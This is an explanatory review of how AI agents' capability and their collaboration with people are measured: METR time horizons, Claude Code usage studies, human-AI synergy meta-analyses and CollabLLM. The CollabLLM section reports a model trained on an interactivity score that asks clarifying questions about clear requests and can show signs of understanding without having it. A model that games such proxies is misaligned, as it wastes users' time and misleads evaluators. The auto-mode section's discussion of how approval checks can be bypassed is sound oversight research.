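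The curve is logistic. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give a formula that is equivalent to

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *β* × log₂(*h* ÷ *t*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the agent's time horizon, and *β* is how steeply success falls each time the length doubles.

Suppose an agent has a horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6. A 2-hour task is three halvings shorter than the horizon, so the log-odds of success are 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, and the chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−1.8)), or 86%. A 64-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, which gives log-odds of −1.2 and a 23% chance of success.

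The same curve reaches 80% success at 3.2 hours and 99% at about five minutes. Someone who needs the agent to be right nearly every time could therefore trust it only with tasks much shorter than 16 hours. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a 16-hour horizon might need only an afternoon for a task that takes a person 16 hours.

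The 50% figure is also an average across tasks of a given length, so the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR looked at how GPT-5 did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to its estimated horizon at the time. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A person who could learn to predict which tasks fall into which group could delegate much more safely than the 50% figure suggests, but the horizon doesn't provide that information.

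### From one hour to a working week

In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR released a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table gives four of those estimates and the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 that Cotra reported, after joining METR, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

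| Model | Released | 50% time horizon (hours) | Uncertainty range (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 | 1.2 to 3.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 | 2.0 to 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 | 2.8 to 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 | 5.3 to 66 |

The uncertainty grew as models approached the limit of what the tasks could measure. Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 tasks, up from 170, and 31 of them take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest.

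The choice of tasks also affects the results. On the new set, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that a statistical correction had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the January figure for Opus 4.5 is probably a little high.

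By May, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR published new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months.

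The update also includes more open-ended tasks, on which models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

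The trend is more certain than any one model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were all too long or too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

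Equal steps on METR's chart don't always represent equal progress either. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task was for AI systems and found almost no difference, on average, between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

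### Nobody to ask

METR makes its tasks self-contained and well specified so that they are fair to both people and agents. The people it times generally get the same instructions as the agents and have little background knowledge of the task. METR compares these people to new employees or freelancers who have never seen the project. In most real work, people rely on common ground such as earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with the project.

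No client or colleague takes part in METR's tests, so the agent can't ask what the instructions mean. It shouldn't need to, because METR has tried to remove anything unclear. This makes the time horizon a cleaner measure of technical ability, but never noticing ambiguity doesn't lower an agent's score.

Tests of repair suggest that the difference can be large. Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 12 hours by METR's method, but it solved less than half as many of Trinh and colleagues' database tasks when it had to ask for missing details as when it had them from the start.

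The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, comes closer to ordinary work because it uses projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. The agent gets the client's written brief and files and produces a finished product, and people judge whether it is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent in 2025 met this standard on 2.5% of the projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

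These briefs come from real clients, so they may be less complete than METR's instructions. But the agent still can't talk to the client, and the index excludes work that consists largely of client contact, such as tutoring. The original freelancer may have asked questions or sent a draft before delivering the work. If so, the index compares an agent's first attempt with work shaped by the client's answers or feedback. An agent may fail a project because it lacked the skill or because it misread the brief, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

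Other tests of real work also give less impressive results than the time horizon. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly ties with Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, but its work on these tasks scored 17 points lower.

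*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of METR's 80% horizon with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. The estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for real work and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam derived the horizons from another index of AI ability.

Real work differs from METR's tasks in more than the need to collaborate, so poor collaboration may not explain all of this gap. The standards may be higher, the code more tangled and some of the tasks impossible. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole and not only by automatic checks. An agent can fail such a review even if it understood the request perfectly.

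### What happens in ordinary use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how often, in real use, people interrupt an agent and the agent stops to ask them questions. The company studied Claude Code, its coding agent, mainly between October 2025 and January 2026. It measured the length of each turn, from when Claude starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or the user interrupts it.

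The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turns quickly got longer. In early October, one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes, and by January that threshold had risen to more than 45 minutes. It then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled.

Anthropic compared these times with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and concluded that people give models less freedom than the models could handle. It also cautioned that the two figures measure different things. An agent that works seven times as fast as a person would finish a task that takes a person five hours in about 43 minutes, so the longest turns may already be close to the model's horizon. The steady growth of the longest turns is better evidence for Anthropic's conclusion, because they should have jumped with each new model if greater ability alone explained the growth.

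Users changed how they supervised Claude as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, versus 5% for users with about 10 sessions.

Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that the experienced users may also have been attempting harder tasks. People who reach 750 sessions may have been unusual from the start, so the figures don't show that any one person's habits changed.

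Claude also stopped to ask for clarification, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. People also interrupted more on complex tasks, but the increase was smaller.

The table gives the most common reasons for both kinds of stop. It covers 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
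|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
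| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of Claude's stops were to clarify an unclear request, the situation that most tests of clarifying questions examine. Claude most often stopped to offer users a choice between approaches, which is closer to planning together. A benchmark of useful questions should include these choices, because an agent could fully understand a request and still need to know which of two good solutions the user prefers.

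People interrupted the agent about six times as often to supply context or correct it as to change what they wanted. The controlled tests of interruption include all three, but a test meant to imitate the use of Claude Code would give much more weight to additions and corrections than to changes of mind.

Anthropic also analysed nearly a million individual actions by agents its customers had built on its models. People had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. This is consistent with the finding that people and Claude stopped each other more on complex tasks. A complex task can involve hundreds of actions, so a person may step in several times and still not be involved in most of them.

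The study covers real work on a very large scale. But Anthropic was studying its own product, and its own model judged how complex the tasks were and why each stop occurred. Because of privacy rules, the researchers couldn't read the conversations to check those judgments. They separately checked how the model classified single actions and found that it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. The data also don't show whether Claude's questions were useful, and Anthropic notes that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. To find out whether a question was useful, researchers would have to check whether the user's answer changed what Claude did next.

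### When automatic approval became the default

Anthropic changed the conditions behind these figures in August 2026. Until then, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on most individual and team plans would use an automated check instead from 14 August. The check blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand. In October, Anthropic extended the new default to most of its other apps.

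The company's main argument was that people had stopped reading the requests, 97% of which they approved. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic's research vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, while the automated check blocked it in 89% of cases. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, and the company had an interest in the result. But the decline over a session fits the 97% approval rate in ordinary use.

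Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, compared with 3% of its requests to act. Users can see from a plan how the agent has understood the whole task, while a request to run a command only lets them judge one step. Removing those requests may therefore do little harm to common ground, provided the agent still presents its plans.

The automated check cannot replace that kind of review. If a user wants a report on this year's sales and the agent writes one on last year's, a check for dangerous actions would probably let it continue, because the agent has done nothing destructive.

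The change makes the February figures harder to compare with later ones. Before August, people who used automatic approval had usually chosen it, so its growing use among experienced users was some evidence of trust. Now many people use it without having chosen it. Turns may also get longer simply because the agent no longer waits for approval.

The new default creates a natural experiment, which Anthropic has the records to analyze. If people interrupt more because they have stopped approving each action, new users who start with automatic approval should interrupt in about 9% of turns from the beginning. If interrupting depends on experience, their rate should start near 5% and rise.

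### Does autonomy replace collaboration?

The best evidence that stronger agents need less help comes from Anthropic's staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. A stronger model may need fewer corrections because it makes fewer mistakes. It may also resolve more ambiguities alone. For example, if a manager asked it to send "the budget" to a client, it could read earlier emails to work out which file the manager meant.

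These figures don't isolate the effect of a better model. The staff were learning to use the tool while Anthropic was improving it, and people who work at an AI company are unusual users. The success rate covers only the hardest tasks, while the number of interventions is an average over all sessions. Staff may have stepped in less because they were watching less closely, although one might then have expected more failures.

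However, an agent needs both technical ability and a correct understanding of the request to succeed. Suppose an agent correctly understands 80% of requests and always fails on the rest. With a 16-hour horizon and the same slope as before, it completes 86% of the 2-hour tasks it understands, so its overall success rate is 0.8 × 0.86 = 69%. If its horizon grows to 64 hours, it completes 95% of the tasks it understands, but its overall rate rises only to 76%. Misunderstandings then cause 84% of its failures, up from 64%.

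In this example, collaboration becomes a larger share of the remaining problems as agents get stronger. This assumes the 80% stays the same. If stronger models also get better at inferring what people want, misunderstandings could fall as quickly as technical failures. METR's results can't show whether this is happening, because its tasks leave little to misunderstand.

A misunderstanding can also waste more work when an agent runs unattended for longer. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of misreading the request for an eight-hour job. If the user checks only at the end, the expected waste is 0.05 × 8 hours, or 24 minutes of the agent's work. If the user checks after the first hour and spots any misreading, the expected waste is 3 minutes. That one early check prevents most of the waste. Further checks help only if new misunderstandings can arise later, which is often possible. For example,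 the agent may open a database and find two columns that both fit the request.

An agent's time usually costs much less than a person's, so 21 wasted minutes may not matter much. A missed deadline, the hours someone spends reviewing the wrong product, and any actions the agent can't undo are likely to be greater losses. If the agent can redo an eight-hour job overnight, the user may sensibly prefer an occasional failure to frequent questions.

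Collaboration may also change form as agents do more. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Each message from an expert user set off about 12 actions, compared with 5 for novices. Novices' sessions ended in success with firm evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users with intermediate or greater expertise.

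One reading is that people who know their subject can give an agent enough information in one message for it to work alone for longer. Autonomy would then still depend on good communication at the start. However, Claude judged users' expertise from the same transcripts, partly by how precisely they gave directions and who corrected whom. A smooth session may have made its user look more expert, so the link between expertise and success could be weaker than it appears.

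An experiment could decide between the two views by giving a weaker and a stronger agent the same realistic, incomplete requests. In some runs the agent would have no contact with the user, in others it could ask questions only at the start, and in the rest it could talk to the user throughout. Suppose contact raises the weaker agent's success rate from 40% to 60%. Ability is replacing collaboration if contact raises the stronger agent's rate from 70% to only 75%, but contact is as valuable as before if that rate rises to 90%. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that used part of this design, with people working on the same task with either a stronger or a weaker model.

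Companies could also learn from their own records if these showed, for each correction, when the misunderstanding began, when somebody noticed it, and how much work the agent then discarded. If people step in less on tasks of the same difficulty as agents get stronger, and discarded work doesn't increase, the interventions they skipped were probably unnecessary. If discarded work rises with the length of the runs, people are probably finding the same misunderstandings later.

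## Do measures of collaboration predict how well people and AI work together?

Little direct evidence shows that measures of collaboration predict how well a person and an AI system will do together. People with AI usually do better than people alone, but on average they do worse than the better of the two working alone. Agents that can talk to their users sometimes produce better work than agents that can't. However, people can like a partner, or feel that it speeds them up, even when their results are no better. A model that asks more questions may also take up more of their time without improving the work.

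### Two standards of success

Researchers compare a pair's result with two baselines. They call the pair's gain over the person alone augmentation, and its gain over whichever partner does better alone synergy:

augmentation = pair's score − person's score alone

synergy = pair's score − the higher of the two partners' scores alone

Suppose a doctor diagnoses 70% of cases correctly, an AI system 85%, and the two together 80%. Augmentation is +10 points because the pair does better than the doctor alone, and synergy is −5 because the pair does worse than the system alone. The doctor has good reason to feel that the system helped, even though synergy is negative.

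*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments, mostly with older, non-generative AI. Synergy averaged −0.23 standard deviations. Pairs tended to gain when the person alone did better than the AI system alone, and to lose when the AI system did better. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the losses came in decision tasks, while pairs creating content tended to gain, and that the studies from 2022–23 showed no overall effect.

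The newer studies in Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, all use generative AI. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, augmentation averaged +0.53 standard deviations. Synergy averaged −0.35 (uncertainty range −0.52 to −0.18). Only 171 of the comparisons could measure it, because most experiments never tested the AI system alone.

The way researchers calculate synergy may account for part of the loss. If a person and an AI system are equally good, one will still score higher by luck, and the pair has to beat that score to show synergy. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

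Pairs did better by both standards when the partners divided the work, and augmentation was greater when the AI system gave explanations. Both features describe how researchers organised the work and don't measure how well a particular pair understood each other. Studies in which partners divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

The best predictor of how much AI helped people was whether the person or the AI did better alone. This complicates testing a measure of grounding. If stronger models also ask better questions, the measure would rise with the amount of help people got from AI, even if the questions made no difference. A fair test would first predict the pair's result from both partners' solo scores, then check whether adding the grounding measure improves the prediction.

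### Developers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a random draw decided whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

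*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. Both estimates are compatible with no effect. The trial probably missed the cases where AI helps most, because 30% to 50% of the developers withheld some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR (2026) therefore thinks the real speed-up was probably larger, but considers the data very weak evidence of its size.

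A gain for one person can also create work for another. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. The tools made coding more productive, but only part of the gain carried through to the firms' software output. After firms adopted agents, code reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. A test that ended when the developer and the agent finished their work would miss this extra reviewing effort.

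### Agents that talk to their users

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) compared agents that can talk to a user with agents that work alone. The user and the agent share a workspace, such as a document, and either can act or send a message at any time. In 150 sessions, 99 people worked with a GPT-4o agent to plan a trip, analyse a table of data, or write the related-work section of a paper. Each person then compared the result with what an autonomous agent had produced from the opening request alone.

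| Task | Preferred the joint result | Rating of the result (0 to 1) | Satisfaction with the collaboration (1 to 5) | Balance of initiative (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel plan | 86% | 0.79 | 3.78 | 0.88 |
| Data analysis | 74% | 0.80 | 4.06 | 0.74 |
| Related work | 66% | 0.60 | 3.06 | 0.63 |

People judged work they had helped make, which may have led them to rate it more generously. The autonomous agent also never learned about preferences that a person mentioned later. The results are good evidence that contact with the user helps an agent, but they don't measure synergy, which would require results from people working without an agent.

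The last column is a measure of the process. A language model marked the messages that directed the work or established a shared belief, and the researchers calculated

balance = −[*p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)]

where *p* is the person's share of those messages. If the partners take the initiative equally often, the balance is 1. If one of them sends nine of every ten such messages, it is 0.47.

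Shao and colleagues also tested eight collaborative agents with a simulated user. They used four models, each with and without a planning module that had the model first decide whether to act, send a message or wait. The correlation between balance and the quality of finished work was 0.28 for travel plans, 0.54 for related-work sections and 0.23 for data analysis. With only eight agents, none of these correlations is clearly different from zero.

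Comparing each model with and without the planning module is more informative. The module made initiative more balanced in all 12 comparisons and improved the quality of the finished work in 10. This is some of the better evidence that process and outcome improve together, although the extra planning step may have improved the work in some way other than by balancing initiative.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained a model to collaborate. Developers often train models by rating single replies, which favours an answer that looks complete over a question that would lead to a better one. CollabLLM, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, instead gets credit for how the conversation turns out. For each possible reply, a simulated user continues the conversation with the model for a few turns, and the researchers calculate

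reward = success at the task − penalty for length + interactivity

where another language model rates the interactivity from 0 to 1.

The researchers then had 201 people each write a document with one of three assistants: the ordinary Llama model, the same model with a prompt to ask questions, or CollabLLM. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the ordinary model, and people spent 10.4% less time. They spent 15.6% less time with CollabLLM than with the prompted model. These figures imply that people took about 6% longer with the prompted model than with the ordinary one. One user complained that the prompted model kept asking the same questions.

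Poelitz and colleagues cite CollabLLM as evidence that collaboration improves when models do more of what builds common ground. The time figures support a narrower claim, because the prompted model also asked questions. The benefit seems to depend on which questions a model asks and when, which a count of questions would miss. It is also unclear whether an independent reader would have noticed an improvement, since participants rated their own documents.

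### Ratings, fluency and results

Researchers can also ask people what a partner was like to work with. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) developed two questionnaires that people answer on a scale from 1 to 6.

The Perceived Cooperativity Scale has 14 statements drawn from the theory of joint activity. They cover eight qualities of a good partner, including being predictable, accepting direction and knowing its limits. One statement reads, "I had the feeling that the agent could communicate its status to me." The Teaming Perception Scale has nine statements, three each about the team as a whole, the person's contribution and the partner's contribution.

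In total, 409 people tested the scales. Ninety-four students played the card game Hanabi, 182 people checked facts with a chatbot, and 133 drivers rated a trip planner for electric cars. Each student played with another person, with an agent that followed rules based on human play, and with an agent that had learned by playing with the rule-based one. The table gives their average ratings:

| | Person | Rule-based agent | Trained agent |
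|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Team as a whole | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Partner's contribution | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Own contribution | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

The cooperativity scale clearly separates a good partner from a bad one. But the students learned which partners were human before they gave their ratings, and knowing this may have influenced the small difference between the person and the rule-based agent. They also rated their own contribution about the same with every partner, so those ratings are of little use for assessing a particular team.

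People's answers to the 14 statements tended to rise and fall together, so the scale gives a single score, which can't show that an agent is predictable but hard to redirect. The score also had an average correlation of 0.74 with how competent the partner seemed, so it may partly reflect a general impression of ability.

Attig and colleagues dropped a fifteenth statement, about whether the partner could tell that the two had different approaches to the goal. Of all the statements, it comes closest to measuring whether a partner notices a gap in common ground, but people had little confidence in their answers to it. Researchers therefore probably need to test that ability through behaviour. Attig and colleagues recommend comparing the scales with task performance and error rates, which they have not yet done.

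Roboticists can measure how smoothly a person and a robot work together without asking the person. Guy Hoffman proposed four measures of this fluency: the share of time the person is idle, the share the robot is idle, the share both are active, and the delay between one partner finishing and the other starting.

Suppose a person spends two minutes writing instructions for an agent. After a minute in which neither is active, the agent works for six minutes. The person works on another part of the job for the first two of those six minutes, waits for the other four, and then spends a minute reviewing the result. Over the ten minutes, the person is idle for 50% of the time and the agent for 40%. Both are active for 20%, and the delay before the agent starts takes up 10%.

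Idle time is harder to interpret with software agents than with robots. Some of METR's developers did unrelated work while an agent was running, so a measure of idle time would overstate how much time they lost. An agent can also reduce delays by guessing instead of asking a question it should have asked.

Fluency may improve people's satisfaction more than the quality of the work. Shao and colleagues compared their usual interface with one that required the person and the agent to take turns. Twenty professionals tried both versions for each of two tasks, always with the same agent. Without turn-taking, satisfaction rose from 3.55 to 3.95 for travel planning and from 3.55 to 4.25 for data analysis, but ratings of the result rose by only 0.03 and 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

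People can also get a good result from a collaboration they don't much enjoy. In the related-work task, they preferred the joint result 66% of the time but gave the collaboration a neutral rating, because they often had to direct the agent step by step. In an earlier study of Hanabi, a team's score only weakly predicted how people rated their partner. Researchers therefore need to report satisfaction, fluency and performance separately.

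### Do simulated users behave like people?

Many of these tests use a language model in place of the user, because people are expensive and slow to recruit. Shao and colleagues checked whether their simulated user was realistic. Annotators judged its behaviour plausible in 90% of sampled sessions. When asked which of two sessions involved the simulated user, they were right in 57% of the cases where they felt able to choose, which is not clearly better than guessing.

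But a test also needs simulated users to produce the same results as people. Real users of the GPT-4o agent always got a finished product. With a simulated user, the same agent finished 74% of travel plans, 97% of related-work sections and 89% of data analyses. The simulated sessions had a limit of 30 steps, which may explain some of the difference, but Shao and colleagues attribute the real users' 100% completion rate to their efforts to get the task done.

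The simulated user in CollabLLM seems to have been too patient. Prompting the model to ask questions shortened its side of a document conversation with this user from 2,490 tokens to 2,180, but real people took longer with the same prompt. The writing tasks differed, and token counts don't measure time. Still, a person may tire of repeated questions that a simulated user will keep answering.

Simulated users may also be too clear about what they want. In CollabLLM, the simulated user worked towards an existing article, while the real participants began with only a rough idea. A model that is good at finding out what a user already wants may be less good at helping someone work out what they want.

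The kinds of mistakes agents made with real and simulated users were more similar. Shao and colleagues sorted the mistakes into 26 types and found a rank correlation of 0.80 between how often each type occurred with real users and with simulated ones. Simulation may therefore be better for finding an agent's faults than for deciding which agent is best. Before using simulation to rank agents, researchers could test a few with both kinds of user and check whether the rankings match.

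### Can a language model label grounding acts?

Researchers often use a language model to count clarifying questions, acknowledgements and repairs. Elizabeth and colleagues warn that current methods detect these acts poorly and that their results often differ from human labels. Some important acts are also rare in the available data, and studies define them differently, so counts are hard to compare across studies.

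Even a fairly accurate labeller can distort a comparison between models when the act being counted is rare. Suppose clarifying questions make up 2% of one model's turns and 6% of another's, and a labeller recognises 80% of them but also wrongly labels 2% of other turns as clarifying questions. The measured rates would be 3.6% and 6.7%, so the second model's rate would appear to be less than twice the first's when it is actually three times as high. More than half of the turns counted for the first model would be mistakes.

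If the labeller's error rates are known, a researcher can correct for them:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

For the first model, this gives (3.56% − 2%) ÷ (80% − 2%) = 2%. Estimating the detection rate takes many examples, and Shaikh and colleagues' hand-labelled sample, with its seven clarifications, was too small. Researchers should collect extra examples of rare acts and estimate the detection rate separately for each model, because a labeller may recognise one model's style of question more easily than another's.

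A second language model can also check the first. Vaccaro and colleagues used a model from a different family to do this for their meta-analysis, but they caution that different models may make similar errors.

### Rewarding the signs of understanding

A model can repeat its partner's words and acknowledge every message without understanding much. Poelitz and colleagues point out that language models can perform grounding acts without a shared plan or goal, just as they can shorten their descriptions because a prompt tells them to.

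CollabLLM shows how a score for outward signs can diverge from the result. Wu and colleagues trained several versions by different methods and tested them with a simulated user. For documents, they measured how similar the result was to the article the user had in mind:

| Version | Similarity to the article | Interactivity (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 32.2 | 46 |
| Prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 62 |
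| CollabLLM, trained with PPO | 38.5 | 78 |
| CollabLLM, trained with online DPO | 36.8 | 92 |

The most interactive version produced the best results in mathematics, but not in document writing or programming. Interactivity was part of the reward in training, so a high interactivity score partly shows that the training worked as intended.

In another test, CollabLLM responded to 53% of ambiguous questions with a clarifying question, compared with 15% for GPT-4o. But it also did so for 28% of clear questions, compared with 4% for GPT-4o.

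One remedy is to score what happens after a reply. In one of CollabLLM's programming examples, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The assistant could reply with a program that also removes common words, which the user never requested, or it could ask what the user needs. A language model rating helpfulness gave the program a higher score because it looked more complete. When the researchers also scored the next few turns, the question scored higher because it led to a correct program.

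Another remedy is to use a task like the tile puzzle from Poelitz and colleagues, where a false agreement leads to a wrong move. A tester could also run the same conversation twice, changing only the user's answer to the assistant's question. If an assistant asks which of two budgets to send and then sends the same file whatever the user replies, the question should earn no credit.

Elizabeth and colleagues leave the effect of grounding on task success and user satisfaction to future research. They also consider task success alone an ambiguous sign of grounding, since a pair can succeed for other reasons.

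### Whose score is it?

A good result may be due to the model, the person, the interface or the way a particular pair works together. METR's pilot isolated the effect of the model by randomly assigning people either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 for the same research task. They had eight hours to speed up a program for training AI models. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. To find out whether Fable 5 was a better partner or just a better programmer, researchers would also need to test each model without a person.

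Conversely, the turn-taking experiment changed only the interface and kept the same agent. Satisfaction rose, so anyone using a survey to compare two products could easily credit a model with the benefits of its interface.

Swapping partners can separate these influences. The Hanabi study by Attig and colleagues comes close to this design because each student played with three kinds of partner in a partly balanced order, but they used the games to compare ratings, not to separate each partner's effect on the score.

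Suppose Ana and Ben each work with two agents and get these scores:

| | Agent A | Agent B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70 | 80 | 75 |
| Ben | 60 | 90 | 75 |
| Average | 65 | 85 | 75 |

Agent B is 20 points better on average, and Ana and Ben are equally good overall. If only these averages mattered, both people would score 65 with agent A and 85 with agent B. Ana does 5 points better than this with agent A and 5 points worse with agent B, while Ben does the opposite. In general,

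pair's score = overall average + person's effect + agent's effect + pairing effect + chance

With only one score for each pair, researchers can't separate the pairing effect from chance, so each pair has to do several tasks of similar difficulty. Half of the people should start with each agent, because people get better with practice and carry habits from one agent to the next. The agents should start each partnership without any memory of other users.

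With enough pairs, researchers could then test whether those that repair misunderstandings well, or predict each other accurately, also score higher than their separate averages would suggest. If so, the collaboration measure reflects something about the partnership. If the measure rises and falls only with the agent's average, it may only identify the stronger model. Having each pair use two interfaces would also show how much of agent B's lead depends on the interface.
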